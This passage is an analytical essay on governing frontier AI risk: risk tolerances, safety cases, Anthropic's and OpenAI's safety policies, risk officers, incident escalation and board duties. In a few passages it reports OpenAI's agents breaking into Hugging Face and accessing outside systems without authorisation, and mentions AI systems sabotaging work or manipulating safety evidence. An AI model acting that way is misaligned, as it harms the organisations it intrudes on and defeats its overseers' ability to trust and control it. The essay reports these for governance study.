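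Suppose a developer sets a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year for a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. Its experts expect two serious attempts a year to misuse the model for such an attack. They think that if the safeguards fail, an attempt has a 5% chance of success, and that if the safeguards hold, the model gives no help. All these numbers are invented. For small probabilities, the yearly risk is roughly:

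attempts per year × chance that safeguards fail × chance of success if they fail

With no working safeguards, the risk is 2 × 5%, or 10% a year, which is a thousand times the tolerance. The safeguards may therefore fail in at most one attempt in a thousand, or 0.1%. The answer changes in proportion to each guess:

| Change | Attempts per year | Success if safeguards fail | Tolerance per year | Highest permitted failure rate |
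|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 2 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| More attempts | 20 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Fewer attempts | 0.2 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| More capable model | 2 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Less capable model | 2 | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Looser tolerance | 2 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Stricter tolerance | 2 | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

The pairs of indicators come from calculations like these. If the experts based the 5% on a biology test score of 60%, the developer can record that a score of 60% requires a failure rate of 0.1% or less. If they think a score of 80% would raise the attackers' chance to 50%, that score requires a failure rate of 0.01% or less. A weak model that gave attackers only a 0.005% chance would need no safeguards against this attack, because the risk would already be within the tolerance.

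The developer has to define failure carefully, because an attacker whose request is refused can rephrase it and try again. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 requests has about a 9.5% chance that at least one does. If one answer is all the attacker needs, the yearly risk is then almost 1%, about 95 times the tolerance. So the 0.1% has to apply to an attacker's whole campaign. To be 95% confident of a rate that low from testing alone, the developer would need about 3,000 independent simulated campaigns without a failure, run by testers as skilled and persistent as real attackers. Few companies could afford that, so they would have to combine tests with other evidence.

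The example also assumes that attackers never succeed without the model. Suppose instead that they'd succeed in 0.1% of attempts using only textbooks. Two attempts a year would then carry a risk of 0.2%, which is 20 times the tolerance, even without the model. The developer could exclude this existing risk by counting only the risk its model adds, which specialists call marginal risk.

Marginal risk is a reasonable measure, but it depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use different baselines, including human performance. Comparisons with other companies' models are especially easy to abuse. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the rival model before it, the risk is about 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though every developer can truthfully report a small increase. A fixed baseline, such as what attackers could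 do without AI, would show the full increase.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Instead of probabilities, most developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Thresholds are attractive because a company can test its own model's abilities without knowing how many people are planning an attack, which it can't measure.

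Capability thresholds leave out the context in which a model is used. In the table above, the same model needs safeguards ten times as reliable when attempts rise from two to twenty a year, but its test score stays the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly argues that capability thresholds show that a harm is possible but often neglect outside factors that affect how likely it is.

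Capabilities have also been harder to test than developers expected. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The company had already turned on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. This suggests that a threshold can still be useful when the tests are unclear, if the developer treats doubt as a reason to act.

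A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. Campos and colleagues expect that capability tests alone won't be enough once models clearly have dangerous abilities. Anthropic moved in this direction in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. To address sabotage by AI systems, for example, a developer might show that it monitors its models, that they can't sabotage its work unnoticed, and that they have no tendency to deceive.

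The flexibility is useful because nobody knows which safeguards will work on future models. It also makes a poor argument easier to accept. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's. It adds that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind these assessments, in which case reviewers would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

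A developer that writes a safety case still needs a tolerance to define "safe enough". Anthropic recommends arguing that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but one reviewer may think a 5% increase significant and another may accept 50%. If the developer has a tolerance, the reviewers can at least argue about the same number. The methods work well together. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when it needs a safety case, and use the safety case to set out the evidence that safeguards fail less than 0.1% of the time.

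### Whether anyone can estimate these probabilities

Critics of numerical tolerances can fairly say that the calculations rest on guesses. As with the attacks on water companies, there is no long record to draw on, and experts who have never seen a successful attack may all be wrong in the same direction. A precise-looking answer can also hide manipulation. A manager who needs the permitted failure rate to be 1% can get it by persuading colleagues that a realistic chance of success is 0.5% rather than 5%.

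Aircraft manufacturers face a similar problem. They cannot fly an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so they calculate the risk from the measured failure rates of its parts. An AI developer can measure how often a filter fails against its own testers, but it mostly has to guess how many real attackers there will be and how skilled they will be. The comparison with aviation therefore supports calculating risk this way more than it supports the resulting numbers.

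Campos and colleagues reply that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts. If the hypothetical developer refuses to estimate anything and releases its model with safeguards that fail in 2% of campaigns, it has accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 500, based on the original guesses. The developer may object that two attempts a year is far too many, which would be useful because other people would know which guess is in dispute and could look for evidence.

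I think the reply is a good argument for writing the tolerance down, but a much weaker one for trusting the result. The calculation is probably most useful when run with a wide range of guesses. If attempts could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 a year and the chance of success anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, the permitted failure rate runs from 10% down to 0.001%. Even a range this wide settles some cases. A filter that testers beat one time in five is inadequate even on the most favourable guesses. One that fails in 1% of campaigns might or might not be good enough, and the company should say that it is relying on judgement.

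### Who sets the limit, and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until regulators decide how much risk to the public is acceptable, each developer sets its own limit and can also remove it. Anthropic removed its limit in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy didn't give a probability for acceptable risk, but it implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. The stronger protections that it thinks more capable models will need are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt them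 if its rivals don't.

Anthropic still commits to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. The first applies when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong argument for safety and Anthropic has not yet matched them. An April 2026 update made clear that Anthropic also remains free to pause at any other time (Anthropic, 2026).

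Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer pauses while competitors carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The announcement adds that ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. It cites a report from RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

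Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, describes enormous pressure under the old version to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced the company to stop (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Writing in a personal capacity, he says he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he thought the old policy was distorting its judgement. A SaferAI-style tolerance would create the same pressure, since an expert who raised an estimate from 5% to 50% might halt the company's next model. That is a good reason to have people outside the product team make the estimate.

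The argument from competition is harder to assess. Suppose a careful developer's models carry a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and three rivals' models carry 1% each, for a total of about 3.1%. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to about 3%. The pause makes the public less safe only if it raises the rivals' combined risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because they hire the careful developer's staff or lose the benefit of its safety research. That could easily happen, but nobody has measured it. Any company that believes its rivals are worse can also make this argument, and if all four companies believe that, none of them will pause.

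The old pledge may have been weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, points out that earlier versions had an escape clause. By the second version, this clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain every three to six months why it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

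Other critics were angrier. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but he replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. Whatever employees said, people outside the company had relied on a limit that Anthropic could rewrite.

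Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate, probably through regulation. Karnofsky says more bluntly, "We can't leave this up to the companies." For now, Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic promises to publish any new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn that a limit has been removed until that day.

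## Naming risk owners and a chief risk officer

A risk limit has no effect unless specific people are responsible for applying it. At the hypothetical developer whose model finds flaws in software, a new version may do much better than expected on a hacking test. Someone then has to decide whether the filter is still good enough, and someone who gains nothing from an early release has to be able to challenge that decision. A board that meets a few times a year can't do this work, so the company has to assign it to managers.

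The three lines model is the usual way to divide responsibility for risk. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022), a researcher at GovAI, worked out how an AI company could use it. He considered both big technology companies and then medium-sized laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and found no public sign that either kind of company had adopted the model.

### Which teams belong in which line

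The first line is everyone who builds the models and sells access to them. Schuett would assign responsibility at three levels, starting with the manager of a single AI product or, at a research laboratory, the lead of a single project. Managers of broader areas sit above them, and one executive, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientist, holds the top job. Schuett advises against splitting that job between executives, because each can leave a problem to the other.

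The second line is mainly the risk management team and the lawyers, though where the lawyers belong depends on what they can decide. They are second line if they only write opinions, but first line if they have to make sure the company complies. The same test helps with most teams whose place is unclear.

At the hypothetical developer, the division might look like this:

| People | Line | Their part in the hacking risk |
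|---|---|---|
| Head of the coding model | First | Decides what to release and with which safeguards |
| Engineers who build the filter | First | Keep the filter working and measure how often it fails |
| Central risk team | Second | Questions the measurements and the estimate of harm |
| Lawyers without decision power | Second | Explain what the law requires |
| Internal audit | Third | Checks the work of all the others |

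Big technology companies usually have a risk team, but Schuett found that these teams mostly deal with threats to the business, such as lawsuits. He would expand their role rather than set up a separate team for AI, again because two teams can each assume the other is monitoring a risk. But the wider role needs people with different expertise. A team used to dealing with lawsuits will struggle to question a biologist's estimate of how much a model would help someone work with a pathogen.

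Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid using a safety research team as the second line, even though its members understand the models and worry about the right dangers. He thinks the same of ethics, policy and governance teams, and observes that people on such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

A more basic problem is that safety researchers often build the safeguards. Suppose the risk model requires a filter that fails in no more than 0.1% of attack campaigns, and the safety team's filter fails in 0.4%. If the same team is also the second line, its members have to report, perhaps two weeks before the release, that the filter they spent a year building fails four times as often as allowed. Some would report it, but the company shouldn't depend on that. Because the safety team built the filter, it is part of the first line for that filter, whatever the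 team is called.

Keeping safety researchers out of the second line altogether would also be a mistake. One of the main criticisms of the three lines model, according to Schuett, is that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the people they oversee. In AI, the people with that skill are mostly researchers. A company could move a few of them to the risk team for two years, have them report to a different manager, and bar them from reviewing anything they built.

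### What a risk owner needs

Naming a senior manager as the owner of each risk in the register is easy, but the owner also needs authority over the people and money used to control that risk. For example, if the head of the coding model owns the hacking risk but another department with its own priorities runs the filter meant to reduce it, the owner can only ask for improvements. The company should then either give the owner control of the filter or make the executive above both departments the owner.

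How a company writes its list of risks affects who owns them. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that two categories in NIST's draft, toxic content and dangerous recommendations, partly covered the same outputs. If each category had its own owner, a model that encouraged a user to hurt someone could be the responsibility of both owners or of neither. The paper also advised listing "risk drivers" separately, such as competition between companies, which makes several dangers worse but isn't a separate harm that one manager could control.

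Schuett describes how a risk can go unmanaged. It may be so diffuse that no team is responsible for it, two teams may each think the other is responsible, or the person in charge may lack the time or knowledge. He would rather have too many people covering a catastrophic risk than too few. A company can do this and still name a single owner, as long as it holds that person accountable for the result and treats the others as extra checks.

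Owners also need a reason to care about the risk. Schuett's review includes another criticism, that companies have tended to reward the first line for profit when profit and safety conflicted. A manager who gets a large bonus for releasing by December, and nothing for meeting the required failure rate, will probably judge the filter good enough by December even if it misses that rate. Making the bonus depend on both would help, provided someone other than the manager measures the failure rate.

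### The chief risk officer and the central risk team

The chief risk officer runs the company's risk management process but owns none of the risks. Campos and colleagues insist on this separation because an officer who made the decisions could not credibly challenge them. Murray and colleagues similarly want a senior executive who covers all risk management, including risks to society, and is not responsible for product development. Schuett would have the officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

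A central risk team supports the officer. It advises managers, questions their decisions, tracks risks and prepares information for senior managers and the board. Schuett suggests that the second line could judge how well risk management works by counting the risks identified, the incidents and the staff trained. Incident counts can be misleading because they may fall when staff stop reporting incidents as well as when a company becomes safer.

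The texts include little that would make the officer hard to ignore. Neither Campos and colleagues nor Murray and colleagues specify a budget for the post or protection against dismissal. A company that wants the post to work has to fill these gaps itself, and the right-hand column below shows one way to do so.

| Term of the post | What the texts ask for | What a company could add |
|---|---|---|
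| Mandate | The whole risk process, including harm to society | A list of decisions the officer must see before they are final |
| Independence | No product responsibilities and no ownership of risks | No bonus tied to releases or revenue |
| Reporting line | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | Regular meetings with the committee without the chief executive |
| Access | A team that monitors and tracks risks | Direct access to raw test results |
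| Budget | Nothing specific | Approval by the board committee |
| Dismissal | Nothing specific | Only with the board committee's consent |
| Releases | Advice and challenge | Power to hold a release for a few days |

Schuett reports the criticism that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. For example, a summary that reads "filter performance acceptable" can leave out the 0.4%. If the risk team can open the test results itself, the product team is much less able to show only the flattering ones.

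The power to delay a release is the hardest term to settle. A full veto would make the chief risk officer a decision-maker, which Campos and colleagues want to avoid, and the company would then need someone else to challenge the officer. But if the officer can only advise, the chief executive can overrule that advice the evening before a release, and the board may not hear about it until afterwards. A reasonable compromise is to let the officer hold a release for five working days, which would give the board committee time to meet and decide. If each day of delay cost the company $4 million, an invented figure, a hold would cost $20 million. That is enough to discourage frivolous use, but probably little compared with the cost of releasing a model and later having to withdraw it.

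In the senior risk committee that Campos and colleagues propose, the owners would present their risks and the chief risk officer would challenge them. But committees can make it unclear who is responsible. Schuett quotes a common complaint about the three lines model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The minutes should therefore name the executive who made each decision and record any objection from the risk officer.

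Few developers had an executive risk officer by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found a median score of 0% for having one.

These texts may well be right, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they come from a small group of people who have worked together. Malcolm Murray worked on both SaferAI's framework and the comments to NIST, and Schuett co-wrote the comments as well as his own paper.

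### What the evidence from banks supports

The best-known evidence on the officer's reporting line comes from banking. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared banks' share returns and return on equity (profit relative to the owners' capital) during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or elsewhere, though doing better often meant losing less. The usual signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

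Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength of the whole risk function at American bank holding companies. Their index covered features such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

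Both studies suggest that a powerful risk officer helps, but neither was an experiment. A cautious board may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have done well in the crisis even with a weaker officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this by measuring the index before the outcomes, but the same board may have been cautious in both periods.

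Even if the officers caused the better results, share returns and extreme losses measure what happens to the banks' owners. An officer who protects shareholders well could still approve a release that is reckless towards the public. The officer's mandate is therefore at least as important as the reporting line. If the officer's written duties don't cover harm to society, reporting directly to the board may only give the board better information about the company's own losses.

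A bank's risk officer also has advantages that an AI developer's officer lacks. Banks have decades of records on loan defaults, so the officer can back a warning with figures, and bank supervisors can demand changes if managers ignore it. An AI developer's officer may have only an expert's guess, and the chief executive can look for another expert who disagrees.

The evidence for the three lines model as a whole is weaker still. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, although it is extremely common. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of financial institutions had adopted it. He cites a study of Denmark's 500 largest companies that linked first- and second-line practices to better financial results rather than to lower risk. He suggests that good evidence is missing partly because researchers can't assign companies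 to different structures at random, and because no two companies apply the model in the same way. How a company sets up the lines probably matters more than whether it has them.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Existing posts at AI developers tend to have either authority or independence, but not both. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve safety policies, but these can mean very different things.

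Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to release. The officer also had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. These powers go beyond the advice and challenge that Campos and colleagues ask for.

The independence was weaker because in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. In Schuett's scheme, a chief scientist is at the top of the first line. Kaplan would have understood the models and had the rank to stop a project, but he was also responsible for the research whose results he had to approve. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so anyone judging the company now would need to check who holds the post, what else that person runs and whether they can still block a release.

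### OpenAI's safety posts

OpenAI relies more on a committee. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards for each important model. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

The group has little protection if it disagrees with OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members and chair. Members serve for one year, so leadership can remove a persistent critic by not renewing the appointment. Leadership can also decide without the group, and the framework says the group cannot "filibuster". A request for more tests therefore delays a release only if the chief executive accepts it.

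There are some checks. The board's safety committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with exceptions for very sensitive information, so a chief executive who overrules the group would know that many colleagues could find out. Reversing a decision is most useful before a release, because afterward the company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot undo what users have already done with it.

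OpenAI also has a Head of Preparedness. In February 2026 it gave the post to Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The rules on release decisions give the post no separate veto. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, lists the Head of Preparedness among several officers who can propose changes to the document. The list includes a chief compliance officer and a chief information security officer, but no chief risk officer. For legal purposes, OpenAI assigns responsibility to two of its companies, one American and one Irish, rather than to named people.

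OpenAI's safety reporting lines changed in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team that month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

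Glaese's combined post conflicts with the separation the standards recommend, because research is first-line work. OpenAI's argument for the post, made by its chief research officer, Mark Chen, is that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development" and have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Early involvement does help, because a safety team that is present from the start can change a model's design, while a risk officer who first sees the model a week before release can only object. A company can get this benefit and keep the separation if safety researchers work inside the research department and a separate risk officer, with a different boss, reviews what they produce.

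There is also some evidence that a person in a combined post can stop work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its rules the following month. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Glaese said people could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI also announced then that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. But this pause followed a public embarrassment, and an independent officer is most needed before anything has gone wrong, when someone's doubt is the only reason not to release a model.

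### Escalation when something goes wrong

Campos and colleagues propose a fast route for urgent cases. It needs a person responsible for each step and a time limit, because anyone unsure whether a problem is serious can easily justify waiting.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff assess a possible incident, decide how severe it is, notify the appropriate teams and investigate the cause. They then work out whether the law requires a report and, if so, send it within the legal deadline. The published framework names no owner for an incident and sets no internal deadline, though the separate incident response plan, which contains the details, may do both. The *Preparedness Framework* has a fast track for urgent cases in the Safety Advisory Group but sets no time limit for it.

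A developer can take days to recognise its own role in an incident. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI's Medicare portal breach appears to have lasted much longer. If the outline dates are right, the access took place in June 2026, it was discovered in August, and notification followed on 10 September. On those dates, the breach went unnoticed for at least 32 days (30 June to 1 August), and notification came 10 to 40 days after discovery.

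A reporting deadline would have helped only after the breach was discovered, because until then nobody knew there was anything to report. Before discovery, it might have helped to make someone the owner of the risk of unauthorised access to outside systems, with a duty to look for it. That person could have reviewed a sample of the activity logs every week and told the chief risk officer how much of the activity the monitoring covered. Whether a weekly review would have caught this breach depends on what the logs contained.

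OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. A breach the system doesn't detect can still go unnoticed for weeks, so the risk owner needs to track missed cases as well as the speed of alerts.

After discovery, a deadline could have made a large difference. A developer might adopt a schedule like this one, with invented limits:

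| Step | Who has to act | Limit after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the activity and preserve the logs | Engineer on duty | 1 hour |
| Take charge of the incident | Risk owner | 4 hours |
| Review the owner's assessment | Chief risk officer | 24 hours |
| Inform the board committee | Chief risk officer | 48 hours |
| Notify the organisation affected | Risk owner, with legal advice | 72 hours |

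Under this schedule, notification in the Medicare case would have been due by 3 September even if discovery came on 31 August. If discovery came on 1 August, the deadline would have been 4 August, more than five weeks before the actual notification.

A developer can meet a short limit even though it may not yet know what happened, because a first notice can be brief. The usual objection is that lawyers will want the facts first, since a wrong statement can cause alarm or expose the company to a lawsuit. But the notice can just give the time of the access, the system involved and the name of a person to call, and say that the investigation continues. The organisation affected can then change its passwords and check its own records without waiting for the developer's full report.

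The schedule should also pass an incident automatically to the chief risk officer if the risk owner hasn't taken charge within four hours. The officer can then order the notification, but makes that decision only when the risk owner has failed to. Murray and colleagues recommend that companies set out roles, communication procedures and training for emergencies in advance. A practice run on a Sunday night would show whether the engineer on duty knows whom to call.

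## What the board must know and be able to decide

Suppose the chief risk officer at the hypothetical developer holds back the coding model because its filter fails in 0.4% of attack campaigns, four times the permitted rate. The chief executive wants to release it anyway, and the board committee has five working days to decide. The directors can decide properly only if they already know the limit and why the company chose it, and if nobody can dispute their authority to enforce it.

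Campos and colleagues want the board to oversee senior managers through an audit or risk committee, because no other body in the company has authority over them. Internal auditors report directly to the audit committee, which US law already requires listed companies to have. Financial firms often add a separate risk committee.

The framework is vaguer about what directors decide. Campos and colleagues don't specify who inside the company should approve the risk tolerance or pause development when safeguards fall short. The board is the obvious choice for both. Managers whose bonuses depend on releases shouldn't make the final decision on how much danger a release may involve. If only managers can pause development, nobody can stop them from continuing.

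A company could fill the gaps with a committee charter along these lines:

| Subject | What the directors need to know | What they need to be able to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The limit for each severe harm, and the guesses behind it | Approve the limit and every later change |
| Training | Which dangerous abilities the developer expects, and which safeguards won't be ready | Pause a training run |
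| Release | Measured and permitted failure rates, with the risk officer's objections in full | Delay or refuse a release |
| Risk officer and head of internal audit | What they have found, told without managers in the room | Approve their appointment, budget and dismissal |
| Incidents | What happened and when the company noticed | Order an outside investigation |

Approving changes to the tolerance matters as much as approving it the first time. If the filter fails too often, the easiest way to pass is to persuade someone that the limit should have been 0.5%. Managers can still make that argument to the committee, but they have to make it openly and have it recorded in the minutes.

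Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that advice about risk does little good unless the directors have the expertise to use it and are willing to act. A committee of four might include someone who has tested models for dangerous abilities and someone who has overseen safety at an airline or a nuclear plant. Neither should work for the company or hold a large stake in it. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, a director with $30 million of shares would lose $1.5 million, which could be several times the annual fee for serving.

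### What Delaware courts expect

Directors ordinarily owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They can still spend money on public safety, since they can nearly always argue that an accident would hurt the business. The argument is weaker when most of the harm would fall on others. In the earlier example, a $20 billion safeguard saved the public $50 billion a year and the company only $5 billion. A director who voted for it would need another business reason, though courts seldom second-guess directors who give one.

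Delaware's courts have developed much of the law on what directors must monitor, because so many large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, are incorporated there. Under a 1996 ruling about the healthcare company Caremark, and later cases that built on it, shareholders can hold directors liable for poor oversight if the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. Directors aren't liable for honest incompetence, so a board that sets up a mediocre system in good faith will normally win such a case.

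*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that the first kind of claim could succeed. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had the same problem as the dairy in the earlier example. Listeria contaminated its products, and three people died in an outbreak that came to light in 2015. A shareholder sued the directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received worrying reports about contamination, but the board's minutes gave no sign that the directors heard about them. The company pointed out that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The court held that this didn't show that the board itself had tried to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that sold only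 ice cream.

In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee concentrated on financial risks, and that managers' occasional reports to the board contained only favourable or strategic information. The court also found it plausible that the directors had ignored a warning by treating the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case settled, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million.

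Both rulings came before any trial, so the judges assumed the complaints were true. They still give an AI developer's board a fairly clear minimum. It should have a committee responsible for catastrophic harm, a standing agenda item on the subject, a rule about which test results managers must pass on, and minutes that show the directors discussed those results.

A board could probably meet that minimum and still accept a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, as long as it considered the matter in good faith. Food and aircraft companies also work under more detailed safety rules than AI developers do, which matters because Delaware judges have been readier to fault directors for ignoring the law than for taking a bad business risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. Because shareholders bring these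 cases on the company's behalf, any money recovered goes to the company. Boeing's settlement paid nothing to the passengers' families, who had to make their own claims.

A safety committee does not guarantee safety. Boeing set up a committee for aircraft safety in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found signs that the bolts meant to secure it were already missing when the aircraft left the factory.

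### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors wider duties. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and with its stated mission, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve that mission, even when this lowers the value of their shares in the near term.

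The public benefit corporation form protects a cautious board much better than it restrains a reckless one. Directors who bought a $20 billion safeguard could cite their duty to the public, but directors who refused it could say they had weighed the public's interest and found the cost too high. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and it protects a balancing decision by informed directors with no personal stake unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so someone who lost a relative in an attack could not sue on that ground unless they held enough shares. The minimum is 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

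Directors have so much discretion that it matters a great deal who chooses them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given the power to choose directors to a body outside ordinary shareholder control.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust holds a special share that entitles it to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The share has no economic value, and Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. The trustees can therefore slow a release without losing money on it.

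In October 2026 Anthropic's trust added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, a summary of Fortune's reporting, lists the other members as the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One place was still vacant. None of the four is known mainly for research on AI, so they will depend on others to judge whether a safeguard works.

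The trust's majority on the board was also incomplete in early October. A pseudonymous LessWrong writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who elects each of the seven directors:

- The trust elects four, but one of those seats was vacant.
- Common shareholders elect two, Dario Amodei (the chief executive) and Daniela Amodei.
- Holders of voting preferred shares elect one, Yasmin Razavi.

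The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so he would have decided the outcome if the trust's three directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had voted to go ahead. The trust can solve this problem by filling the empty seat, and directors might not vote in blocs. But anyone judging Anthropic should consider how many directors are in office as well as the number of seats.

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive or veto a release. It can replace the directors it appoints, and the new directors could then vote to do either. The threat of replacement may influence managers over a year, but it would be a slow way to stop a launch planned for next week. Otherwise, the trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

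Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would change the rest of the structure. NDTV Profit reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put growing pressure on the company's governance. Critics object that public shareholders would have little influence over strategy. That could benefit the public, because investors who wanted faster releases couldn't force them, but it would also leave the trust as almost the only outside check on the founders. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, though loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

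### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

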